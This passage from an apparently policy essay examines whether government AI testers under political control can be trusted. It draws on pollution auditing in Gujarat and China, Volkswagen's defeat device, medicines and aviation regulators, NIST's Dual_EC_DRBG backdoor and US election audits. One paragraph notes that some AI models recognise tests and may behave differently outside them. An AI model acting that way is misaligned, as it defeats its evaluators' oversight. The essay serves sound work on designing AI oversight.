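Selective reporting can also mislead when the tester does publish something. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and an institute runs ten different tests for it, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that all ten tests detect the ability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 89 per cent. The minister can therefore usually publish a result that is accurately reported but falsely reassuring.

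Repeating the published test would not expose this. If a test misses a danger because of its design, for example because its instructions never bring out the dangerous ability, an honest outsider who reruns it will get the same clean result. In the inspection model, the chance of detection stays at zero however often outsiders recheck.

The damage is that a reader should learn less from one clean result. Suppose a reader initially thinks the danger is as likely to exist as not, and a safe model passes every test. The institute publishes one clean pass whenever it has at least one.

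| Tests the institute ran | Chance of at least one clean pass if the danger is real | Reader's estimate that the danger is real after seeing one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 49% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 47% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

If the institute ran only one test, a clean pass lowers the reader's estimate from 50 to 17 per cent. If it picked the pass from ten tests, the estimate should barely change, so a reader who wrongly believes there was only one test will be far too confident.

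Publishing all ten results would almost remove the problem in this example. On average eight of the ten would reveal the danger, and the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. That figure assumes the misses are independent, but tests by the same team with the same tools often share weaknesses. In the extreme case, all ten tests succeed or fail together. The minister then finds a clean pass only 20 per cent of the time, but when that happens all ten results are clean, and publishing them all misleads the reader as badly as publishing one.

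Selective reporting is the easier of these faults to catch if the institute published its list of tests before it had any results. A reader who knows that ten tests were planned but sees only one result can infer that the other nine were unfavorable, just as the public in Grossman and Milgrom's models infers bad news from silence.

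## Field experiments and outside measurement: what makes testers report the truth

The inspection model predicts that testers will report honestly if outsiders recheck enough of their work and somebody penalises false reports. Pollution testing offers some of the best evidence on whether real testers behave this way, because a second party can measure emissions from the same chimney, or the air in the same city, and compare the readings.

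### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most such factories choose and pay a private audit firm. Its staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants and send a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors and factories both told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000.

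Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

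- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Factories under the old system paid 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
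- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

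Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, and placed 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a reduction of about 80 per cent. These results come from comparing two groups of factories at the same time, which is better than comparing one group before and after, because anything else that changed in Gujarat affected both groups.

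Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14 per cent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell, while air pollution showed no clear change. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of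 the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose, probably because an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty only when a factory far exceeded the limit. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory slightly exceeded a limit, but in more than 70 per cent where the reading was over ten times the limit.

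The experiment cannot separate the effect of the rechecks from the effects of the other changes. Under random assignment and flat pay, auditors no longer gained business by pleasing the factory. The colleges' visits made false reports more likely to be caught, and accuracy pay penalized auditors who were caught. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks alone would have been a weak incentive, because factories would still have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency.

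Two comparisons provide some evidence about the separate parts, though neither relied on random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, but not under the old one. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after a college had recently rechecked one of their clients. The experiment therefore supports rechecking testers who are already independent of their clients, but does not show how well rechecking would work without that independence.

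The new system did not protect the regulator from politicians. Under India's Water Act of 1974, the state government nominates the board's chair and can give the board binding written directions. Auditors can evidently become much more truthful even while the regulator stays under political control. In this case, though, the board wanted accurate audits, and the researchers, who had no stake in any factory, assigned the auditors. The researchers also warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

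### Chinese air monitors that report to the capital

In China the pressure to falsify was political. City leaders' promotions depended partly on air quality, and the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central ministry, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number. Officials could also skew the figures by choosing where to measure. Beijing shut its roadside monitoring stations before the 2008 Olympics to improve the reported figures, according to Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public*.

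From 2012 the central government automated the system in stages. The instruments that measured PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres across that make up much of smog, stayed the same. But their readings now went straight to the ministry and to public websites every hour. The system also raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and after the change to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Recorded PM10 rose at once by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor weather records showed a similar jump, so the rise came from a change in reporting rather than dirtier air. Because some cities might have picked a switching date that would hide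 earlier cheating, the researchers separately examined the 84 cities that switched at the government's deadline, and found a larger rise of 57 micrograms. The higher readings lasted through the following year.

The amount of cheating varied widely by city. Of 74 cities with enough data to examine individually, 33 showed a statistically significant rise in recorded PM10, and in 12 the estimated rise exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to understate pollution more. Recorded nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 almost always determined a city's official pollution score, so officials seem to have falsified mainly the number that affected their careers.

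An AI testing body could copy this arrangement by sending raw scores to outsiders while a test is still running, before a director or minister has seen them. That would make it hard to suppress or soften a bad result afterwards, but it would not stop anyone from interfering with the test itself. Chinese officials soon began tampering with the sensors. Some sprayed water near the monitors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers.

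In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. The ministry paid the firms, so the cities couldn't choose their monitor or withhold its fee. Each firm also covered cities scattered across several provinces, which was supposed to prevent close ties with local officials.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) uses procurement records to show that the cities found another way to influence the firms. City governments also buy monitoring equipment and services for their own use. After the reform, the chance that a city gave such a contract in any quarter to the firm running its official monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms. The starting rate was 12.5 per cent. Once a city had signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while satellite estimates showed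 no significant change. The extra contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion. Local regulators also punished fewer polluters near the monitors, relative to those farther away.

The cities chose when to sign these contracts, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, and satellites measure ground-level air imprecisely. But reported pollution started falling only once the contracts were signed, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. The researchers roughly estimate that the more polluted cities that signed such contracts lost most or all of the improvement that real-time monitoring had brought elsewhere. The hope of future business was apparently enough to influence a monitor that was formally independent. A company that tests AI models for a government while selling other services to AI developers would face a similar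 temptation.

### The American embassy's monitors

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began measuring the city's air, initially out of concern for its staff. US consulates in Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang followed between 2011 and 2013 (*Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities*). Anyone could look up the readings about 15 minutes after each hour. The readings were typically higher than the official figures, and Greenstone and colleagues credit them with starting the public doubts that led to China's monitoring reforms.

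The embassy readings also gave researchers a way to check the reformed system. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly readings of fine particles from American and Chinese monitors in the five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. The monitors were in different places, so a constant gap between them would prove little. Turiel and Kaufmann therefore estimated the usual relationship between the two sets of readings and looked for hours that departed sharply from it. Chance would produce about 1,012 such hours out of 101,245. They found 1,390, with an excess in every city except Shanghai. In 68 per cent of these hours the Chinese monitors read lower than expected, and these low readings were more likely when the air was very dirty.

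Broken instruments or local weather could also cause odd readings, so Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method in places where they knew more about whether officials had tampered with the monitors. They found no unusual disagreement between neighbouring monitors in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect cheating. In two Chinese cities where the ministry had caught officials tampering with a monitor, the method flagged the months when the tampering took place.

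The excess amounts to fewer than one hour in 200, and the American monitors confirmed that China's air was improving. A system can thus produce honest readings nearly all the time and still fail in the hours that matter most. Random rechecks will usually miss a tester who lies only about the few most important results, so outsiders would do better to recheck every result that could delay a launch, along with a random share of the rest.

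Outside measurement may also change what governments do. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, studied more than 40 American diplomatic sites in places with poor monitoring and found that the tweets led to substantial falls in fine-particle pollution. The embassies could embarrass local authorities but had no power to punish anyone.

The embassies were not politically independent, because they belonged to the State Department, whose head the president can dismiss. Chinese readers still had reason to believe their readings, because the American government gained nothing by making Beijing's air look clean. It might have gained by making the air look dirty, but Chinese scientists could check the readings by taking their own nearby. For AI testing, this suggests that a second government's tester could be a useful check even if its own ministers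 control it, provided the two governments do not want the same answer.

That kind of check lasts only as long as the second government wants to pay for it. In March 2025 the State Department suspended public access to its air data worldwide. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal then withdrew its acceptance of their study of Indian cities because other researchers could no longer obtain the raw data. The American government also halted the monitoring itself that year, according to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*.

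### Volkswagen and the test that always gave the same answer

In Gujarat and China, people falsified measurements. In the Volkswagen case the laboratories measured correctly, but the cars behaved differently during the test.

American regulators approved new cars based partly on a laboratory test in which a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the wheels turn on rollers. The schedule is public, so any properly equipped laboratory can repeat the test and compare results. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised this schedule, which regulators call a defeat device. The software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully when these readings matched a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the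 legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Honest laboratories repeating the test would also have passed the cars, because the software would have recognised the test each time.

For a study published in 2014 by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in the California regulator's laboratory.

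The outsiders' road tests gave the first evidence that something was wrong but did not prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled about half a million cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars under varied conditions and still found high emissions. It took officials with the power to keep cars off the market to get a confession. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

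The EPA acted even though the president can dismiss its head at will, but few American politicians had much to lose when a German company got into trouble. Some European governments had more at stake because they approved cars made by their own national manufacturers. In 2011, the European Commission's research centre had published road measurements in which diesel cars emitted several times the limit. Officials could give an innocent explanation, since the European laboratory test was much gentler than real driving. Still, a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no national or EU authority had searched for defeat devices before the American case.

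In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so factory managers could use a simpler version of the same trick and switch on their filters for the day. Some AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them, an ability called test awareness, so passing a familiar test a second time may reveal little about how they behave in ordinary use. The Volkswagen case suggests that testers should change the conditions as well as repeat the test.

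### When the person in charge wants the false answer

Most of the authorities in these cases wanted to know the truth. The Gujarat board helped design the experiment, and Beijing wanted honest figures from its cities. But a minister who oversees the tester and wants an AI model launched on time may prefer a false result.

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence that testers' incentives cause false reports, because the researchers assigned those incentives at random. But they changed only the auditors' dependence on factories and didn't test independence from politicians. A similar experiment on political independence would protect a random half of a government's testers from dismissal and have outsiders recheck the work of both halves. Governments seem unlikely to agree to that.

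In the Chinese studies, officials had a motive to cheat because politicians controlled their careers. Automation helped because the readings went to a ministry that wanted them to be accurate. If the ministry wanted pollution to look lower, it could use the same system to alter every city's readings in one place. Comparing readings from before and after automation cannot rule this out, although satellites and foreign monitors would probably reveal a large distortion. Outsiders also need to keep their own copies of the data, because the ministry removes hourly readings from its website after 48 hours. Turiel and Kaufmann had to rely on the only website that had saved them for all five cities.

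The embassy monitors are the closest example here to the case of a minister who prefers a false result, because their readings contradicted a national government's published figures. The embassy could sample the air without anyone's permission, just as the West Virginia researchers could test cars already on sale. Outsiders can test a released AI model in much the same way. Before release, they need the company to give them access, so they may be unable to check a government tester's report in time to delay the launch.

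## Regulators under political control whose technical work has been trusted

Politicians control many technical bodies, but outsiders with no reason to be polite still rely on the work of some of them. Four systems have earned such trust: medicines regulation in Singapore and, more narrowly, in China; Chinese civil aviation; cryptographic standards from the American measurement institute NIST; and vote counting in the United States. They differ in who can dismiss the head, what outsiders can and cannot check, and how good the measured record is. At least two have also failed badly, and those failures help to explain what the trust depended on.

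### Medicines in Singapore and China

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) approves medicines and medical devices for sale. The health minister appoints its board, approves the board's choice of chief executive and can give the HSA directions. The chief executive lacks the protected term that FTC commissioners had. China's National Medical Products Administration is even closer to the political leadership, because the State Council, China's cabinet, appoints and removes its head.

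Both have done well in assessments by the World Health Organization (WHO), which rates medicines regulators on four "maturity levels". Level 1 means a country has some elements of a regulatory system, level 3 means it has a stable, working system, and level 4 means advanced performance and continuous improvement. Singapore was the first country to reach level 4 for medicines (HSA, 2022) and, in March 2026, the first to reach it for medical devices (HSA, 2026). China reached level 3 in August 2022, but only for vaccines (WHO, 2022).

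WHO (2023) explains in a manual how assessors arrive at these levels. The regulator first scores itself and WHO checks the scores. A team of WHO staff and experts from other countries' regulators then makes the formal assessment. Singapore's team had 15 international assessors and 4 WHO officials. They work through a long list of requirements, each with a fact sheet on what evidence to ask for, and give each one a score:

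- 0 if there is no evidence that the regulator meets the requirement
- 0.25 if work on it has begun
- 0.75 if the regulator meets it but has only recently started to
- 1 if the regulator has met it consistently over time

Each requirement belongs to one of the four levels. The part of the list that covers the national system as a whole has 60 requirements: 4 at level 1, 7 at level 2, 27 at level 3 and 22 at level 4. To reach level 3 on this part, a country must fully meet all 11 requirements at levels 1 and 2 and all but two of the 27 at level 3, with a plan to meet those two within a year. To reach level 4, it must fully meet all 38 requirements at levels 1 to 3 and at least 80 per cent of the 22 at level 4. Other parts cover particular tasks, such as inspecting factories and testing samples. The country's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any part.

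One level 2 requirement is independence from industry. Assessors look for documents showing that researchers, manufacturers, distributors and wholesalers do not influence the regulator's decisions. If the health ministry also buys the country's medicines, the regulator must show that it decides independently of the purchasing office. The requirement does not cover whether a minister can dismiss the regulator's head or overrule a decision. Researchers have to measure that separately. *COVID-19 kit distribution in six Latin American countries*, for example, scored medicines regulators on whether they were part of the health ministry, who appointed the head and who controlled the budget.

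Because level 3 requires full marks on everything at level 2, China's regulator must have received full marks for independence. Yet the State Council controls both the regulator and China National Pharmaceutical Group, a state company that is one of the country's largest vaccine makers. In its 2021 good regulatory practices, WHO sets a stricter standard than it applies in this scoring. It says regulators should work independently of "politicians, government and regulated entities", and warns that yearly budgets make a regulator easier to influence.

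Outsiders can read the list of requirements and the manual, but not most of the evidence. The assessors may not copy a document without the regulator's permission, and their report stays confidential unless the country agrees to release it. The regulator can also ask WHO to replace an outside assessor, but must give a reason. WHO publishes results for countries at levels 3 and 4 under an agreement made before the assessment. WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (2026) is two pages long. A country missing from the list may have done badly or may never have asked for an assessment, so readers can infer little from its absence, as in Ronald Dye's model of silence.

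The levels also measure systems more than results. WHO's assessors check laws, staffing, procedures and intended outputs, and generally judge the skill of individual staff only indirectly. For example, WHO found China's vaccine regulation sound in 2014, but four years later Chinese inspectors discovered that the company Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine.

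Other regulators provide a check that doesn't depend on WHO. Companies usually submit the same new medicine to American, European and Singaporean regulators, and HSA often uses the other agencies' assessments in its own. If a minister in Singapore pushed through a drug that the others had rejected, specialists would notice. Trade also gives the government a reason to want a competent regulator. A vaccine maker needs WHO approval to sell to United Nations agencies, and it can seek that approval only if its home regulator has reached level 3 (Asian Development Bank [ADB], 2024). A minister who damaged the regulator's reputation would therefore hurt the country's exporters.

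### Chinese civil aviation

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) has even less formal independence. The State Council appoints its head, and the state owns controlling stakes in the three largest airlines the CAAC regulates. Political control of aviation is common elsewhere too. In an OECD survey of its mostly rich member countries, only 50 per cent of economic regulators of air transport were legally independent, compared with 87 per cent of energy regulators.

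China's airlines were dangerous in the early 1990s. Between 1992 and 1994, crashes at Nanjing, Guilin and Xi'an alone killed about 400 people. The government then bought modern Western aircraft, and American officials and manufacturers helped it rewrite its rules and train its inspectors, a process the journalist James Fallows described in *China Airborne* (2012). After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines had no fatal passenger jet crash for more than eleven years. Annual passenger numbers more than doubled, from about 270 million in 2010 to 660 million in 2019.

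This record is good evidence because a government can hardly hide the crash of a large passenger jet. Families, insurers and the companies that lease out aircraft would know, and the country that built the plane has a right to take part in the investigation. But outsiders learn about most near misses and maintenance faults only if the airline or the regulator reports them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation. Its auditors ask each government several hundred standard questions, on subjects such as pilot licensing, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, and request evidence for the answers. A government's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO publishes the scores, and China's has been well above the world average. But the audits don't examine individual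 airlines, and years can pass between full visits.

Foreign regulators also decide for themselves how far to trust CAAC. American and European authorities accept much of its supervision when they let Chinese airlines fly to their airports, but they have been slower to accept its judgement of new aircraft. CAAC certified the C919, China's new passenger jet, in 2022. In 2025, the head of the European Union's aviation safety agency said European approval would take another three to six years, because the agency wanted to examine the design for itself.

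The crash of a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 showed the limits of outside checking. The plane fell from cruising height on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. CAAC led the investigation, although ICAO's standards call for an investigating body independent of the aviation regulator. CAAC announced that staff had met safety requirements before take-off, but it would not publish its preliminary report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China reinforces tight control over plane crash mystery* (2022). Two years later it called the accident "very complicated and rare" and named no cause, according to Aviation A2Z. It has since reportedly refused a request for information on grounds of national security and social stability, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. International standards call for a public statement on every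 anniversary until the final report appears. By spring 2026 CAAC had issued nothing for more than two years, the aviation blog View from the Wing noted.

The data came out anyway, through the United States. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had helped read the flight recorders because an American company built the plane. International rules forbid a country in that position to publish findings without the investigating country's consent. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA* reproduces an e-mail, apparently from the NTSB, that quotes those rules and an American law barring the board from releasing records of foreign investigations. One exception in the law ends the ban two years after the accident, even if the foreign government has published nothing. Somebody, reportedly a Chinese citizen, filed a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, and the NTSB released its analysis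 at the end of April 2026.

The flight data recorder showed that the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" within about a second of each other at 29,000 feet. The autopilot disengaged at almost the same moment, and about three seconds later someone pushed one of the control columns hard forward, according to *China Eastern MU5735*, Fliegerfaust's summary of the NTSB's 33-page document. Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the NTSB identified no technical fault that would explain the crash. Jeff Guzzetti, a former American accident investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the movements looked like an intentional act. The data do not show who moved the switches or why, and the Chinese government had not published a final report when the NTSB's analysis became public.

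Fliegerfaust reports that six CAAC staff worked with the NTSB on the recorder analysis, so CAAC had enough information and skill. It suppressed the result at publication, the fifth of the six acts of oversight. Political control does not always lead to suppression. India's accident investigators also belong to a ministry, but only a month after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in June 2025, they published the finding that its fuel switches had moved to cutoff. The Chinese data reached the public because a foreign agency held a copy and a law set the date after which that agency no longer had to keep it secret. An AI tester could do something similar by depositing its results with a foreign partner that must release them after a set time.

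### Cryptographic standards at NIST

NIST, which also houses the American AI testing centre, publishes the encryption standards that protect bank transfers, medical records and most internet traffic worldwide. The president appoints its director and could dismiss them at will even before *Slaughter*. American law also requires NIST to consult the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes. Foreigners have good reason to be suspicious, but most use NIST's main standards.

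The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key. It accepted 15 designs, published them all and asked cryptographers to break them. The designers had a motive to find flaws in their rivals' work. NIST cut the list to five in 1999, after two public conferences. At a third conference in 2000, attendees gave their opinions of the finalists. Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, came out well ahead, with 86 favourable votes to 10 unfavourable. NIST chose it that October and published its reasons.

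Rijndael uses a fixed table of 256 numbers, which could in principle hide a weakness. But its designers gave a short formula for the table, so anyone can recompute it and see that they had little freedom to plant one. Cryptographers have since attacked the cipher for more than 25 years. A method published in 2011 reduces the work of finding a key by a factor of about four, but the task remains far beyond what anyone can do. The failure to find a serious weakness is good evidence only if people have looked hard, and few technical objects have been studied by so many capable people.

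NIST ran a similar competition from 2016 for encryption that would resist quantum computers, and accepted 69 proposals for its first round. Two later failures show why an open competition is worth the time it takes. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM, broke a version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July two researchers in Leuven broke a version of SIKE, still under consideration, in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither design became a standard. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024 and chose another scheme as a backup in March 2025.

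Parts of the competition were not public. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had worked on several entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA. He later accused NIST of overstating the security of one version of Kyber, the winning scheme. Other cryptographers disagreed with his calculation. Anyone could join that argument because the scheme and the estimates were public, but NIST's conversations with the NSA were private.

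The same institute had earlier published a standard that most cryptographers now believe contained a back door. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, whose origin nobody explained.

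An elliptic curve is a set of points that one can add together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number, which means adding it to itself that many times, is easy. Working backwards to find the number is practically impossible when the numbers are large. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things, where x(...) means the first coordinate of a point:

output = x(s·Q), without its first 16 bits

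next secret number = x(s·P)

Now suppose that whoever picked the points knows a number d such that P = d·Q. That person sees an output and tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits to recover the point s·Q. Multiplying it by d gives

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

and the first coordinate of s·P is the generator's next secret number. A little more output shows which of the guesses was right. From then on, the person can predict every number that the generator produces.

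Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, little more than a year after NIST approved the standard. They could prove that a back door was possible, but not that anyone had the key, because nobody can work out d from P and Q. Outsiders could reconstruct the constants in AES and attack the whole design, whereas the possible flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG depended on how someone had chosen P and Q. The NSA could easily have removed the doubt by deriving the points from a public phrase with a published formula, which would have left it no way of knowing d.

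Unexplained numbers in a standard are sometimes there for good reasons. In the 1970s the NSA influenced the tables in an earlier American standard, DES. Cryptographers suspected sabotage, and for about 15 years the public had no good way to tell whether the NSA had strengthened or weakened DES. In the early 1990s cryptographers learned that the tables protected it against a kind of attack that was secret when its designers chose them.

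Detecting the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG changed little at first. NIST kept the standard after 2007, and some companies kept using it. Reuters reported in 2013 that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make it the default in one of its products. NIST advised against the method only in September 2013, after newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. It removed the method the following year. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's version of the point Q, evidently to read its customers' traffic. In the terms of the inspection model, outsiders caught the problem quickly, but nobody imposed a penalty for six years.

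### Elections run by party politicians

Most American states put an elected politician, usually the secretary of state, in charge of elections. These officials can oversee elections in which they are candidates, as Brian Kemp did in Georgia in 2018 when he won the governorship. The president cannot dismiss them, but they depend on their party for renomination, so it may pressure them to favour one result.

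Paper ballots make it possible to check election officials' work. About 98 per cent of American voters in 2024 lived in places where voting leaves a paper record. Machines normally count the paper, and a risk-limiting audit uses a sample of it to test whether the machine count produced the right winner. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will leave a wrong result uncorrected, so a limit of 5 per cent means at least a 95 per cent chance of correcting one. The statistician Philip Stark proposed the method in 2008, and Colorado ran the first statewide audit of this kind in 2017.

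The most efficient version compares individual ballots with the machine's record of each one:

1. Officials list where every ballot is stored and check that the number of ballots matches the number of votes.
2. They fix the machine's record of every ballot before anyone knows which ballots the audit will examine.
3. They roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a long random number.
4. A published formula turns that number into a list of ballots. Anyone can run the formula and get the same list.
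5. Teams that include both parties fetch those ballots and read them by eye.
6. If the ballots match the machine's records closely enough, the audit ends. If not, officials draw more, and if the doubt remains they count every ballot by hand. The hand count then decides the winner.

Suppose the machines report that one candidate beat another by 51 per cent to 49 in an election with 100,000 ballots, or 51,000 to 49,000. If the reported winner is wrong, the machines gave at least 1,000 ballots to the wrong candidate, since moving one ballot across changes the gap by two. At least 1 per cent of the records are then false, and the chance that a randomly chosen ballot matches its record is at most 0.99. The chance that n ballots all match is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches 299, so 299 ballots without a mismatch are enough. The formulas that states use require slightly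 more, about 310, to leave room for small errors. The number hardly changes if there are five million ballots.

Some voting systems cannot match a paper ballot to its electronic record, so auditors have to draw a sample of ballots and check whether it favours the reported winner. For the same margin and risk limit, this takes about 15,000 ballots on average.

Georgia's 2020 presidential election was a harder test than any statistical example. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, so close that the state counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. The count found several thousand ballots that some counties had missed, and it confirmed that Biden had won. In January 2021 Trump telephoned Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state and a fellow Republican, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger refused. He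 might well have refused even without the paper ballots, but they gave him evidence to cite, and they would have made it hard to change the result unnoticed.

The audits do not test whether officials wrongly removed people from the voter roll or put too few polling stations in one party's neighbourhoods, and they are reliable only if nobody has swapped or lost ballots in storage. Some voters use machines that print the ballot for them, and an audit cannot detect whether the printout matches what the voter chose. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020) describes a mock election in which University of Michigan computer scientists used machines that printed one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 6.6 per cent of the participants reported the error to a poll worker. Only a minority of states require a risk-limiting audit that can change the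 result.

Good evidence does not necessarily persuade people either. In polls for years after 2020, most Republicans still doubted that Biden had won legitimately. The ballots convinced election officials and gave the courts reliable evidence, which was enough for the result to stand.

An AI testing institute could borrow the second, third and fourth steps. It could lock the records of all its test runs, then roll dice in public to choose a sample for outsiders to read. That would expose altered scores, but it would not help with a test the institute never ran.

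### The four systems compared, and how far they can be generalised

| System | Who can dismiss the head | What outsiders can check | Measured record | What stays uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines: Singapore and China | Singapore: a board that the health minister appoints. China: the State Council | WHO's criteria and published levels; other regulators' decisions on the same drugs | Singapore at level 4 for medicines and devices; China at level 3 for vaccines | Most of the evidence behind the levels; low scores that countries keep private |
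| Chinese civil aviation | State Council | Fatal crashes; ICAO scores; foreign approvals | No fatal passenger jet crash from August 2010 to March 2022 | Minor incidents; findings that the government withholds |
| NIST cryptography | US president | Designs, attacks, and constants with a published formula | AES unbroken in practice since 2000; Dual_EC_DRBG withdrawn after about eight years | The origin of unexplained constants; private dealings with the NSA |
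| US vote counting | Voters, in most states | Paper ballots, public dice and the sampled records | Georgia's full hand count confirmed the winner in 2020 | Access to voting; custody of ballots; printouts that voters did not read |

These systems are in the table because they worked, at least for long periods, so they are poor evidence of how often political control is harmless. If 200 regulators around the world answered to ministers and only one in ten did trustworthy work, there would still be 20 from which to choose four good examples. In medicines, WHO's manual says that most of its member states have low regulatory performance, but it does not say how many of their regulators answer to ministers, so a success rate cannot be calculated even there. A fair estimate would start with every politically controlled regulator in some past year, say 2000, and follow all of them, including those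 that failed under pressure.

Comparing two decisions by the same body avoids part of this problem. NIST chose AES and approved Dual_EC_DRBG within six years of each other, and the president could dismiss its director throughout. Political independence therefore cannot explain why one standard earned trust and the other lost it. The NSA also had a role in both periods. Outsiders could examine everything that mattered about AES, but they could not examine how the NSA had picked two elliptic-curve points used in Dual_EC_DRBG. This is only one pair of decisions, though, and NIST may have differed in other ways between them, such as in how many of its staff could challenge the NSA.

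Another, less flattering explanation for the successes is that the governments usually wanted the right answer. Singapore wants other countries to rely on its approvals, China's leaders fly on Chinese airlines, and the American government uses AES to protect secret documents. In the China Eastern and Dual_EC_DRBG cases, at least part of the government apparently preferred that the public not know something, and the agency's competence did not prevent this. A minister who wants an AI model launched on time has a similar motive to withhold information. The only checks that worked in those two cases were ones the government could not block, such as the recorder data in Washington, and even those took four years.

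## Regulators and statistical offices that failed under political or industry pressure

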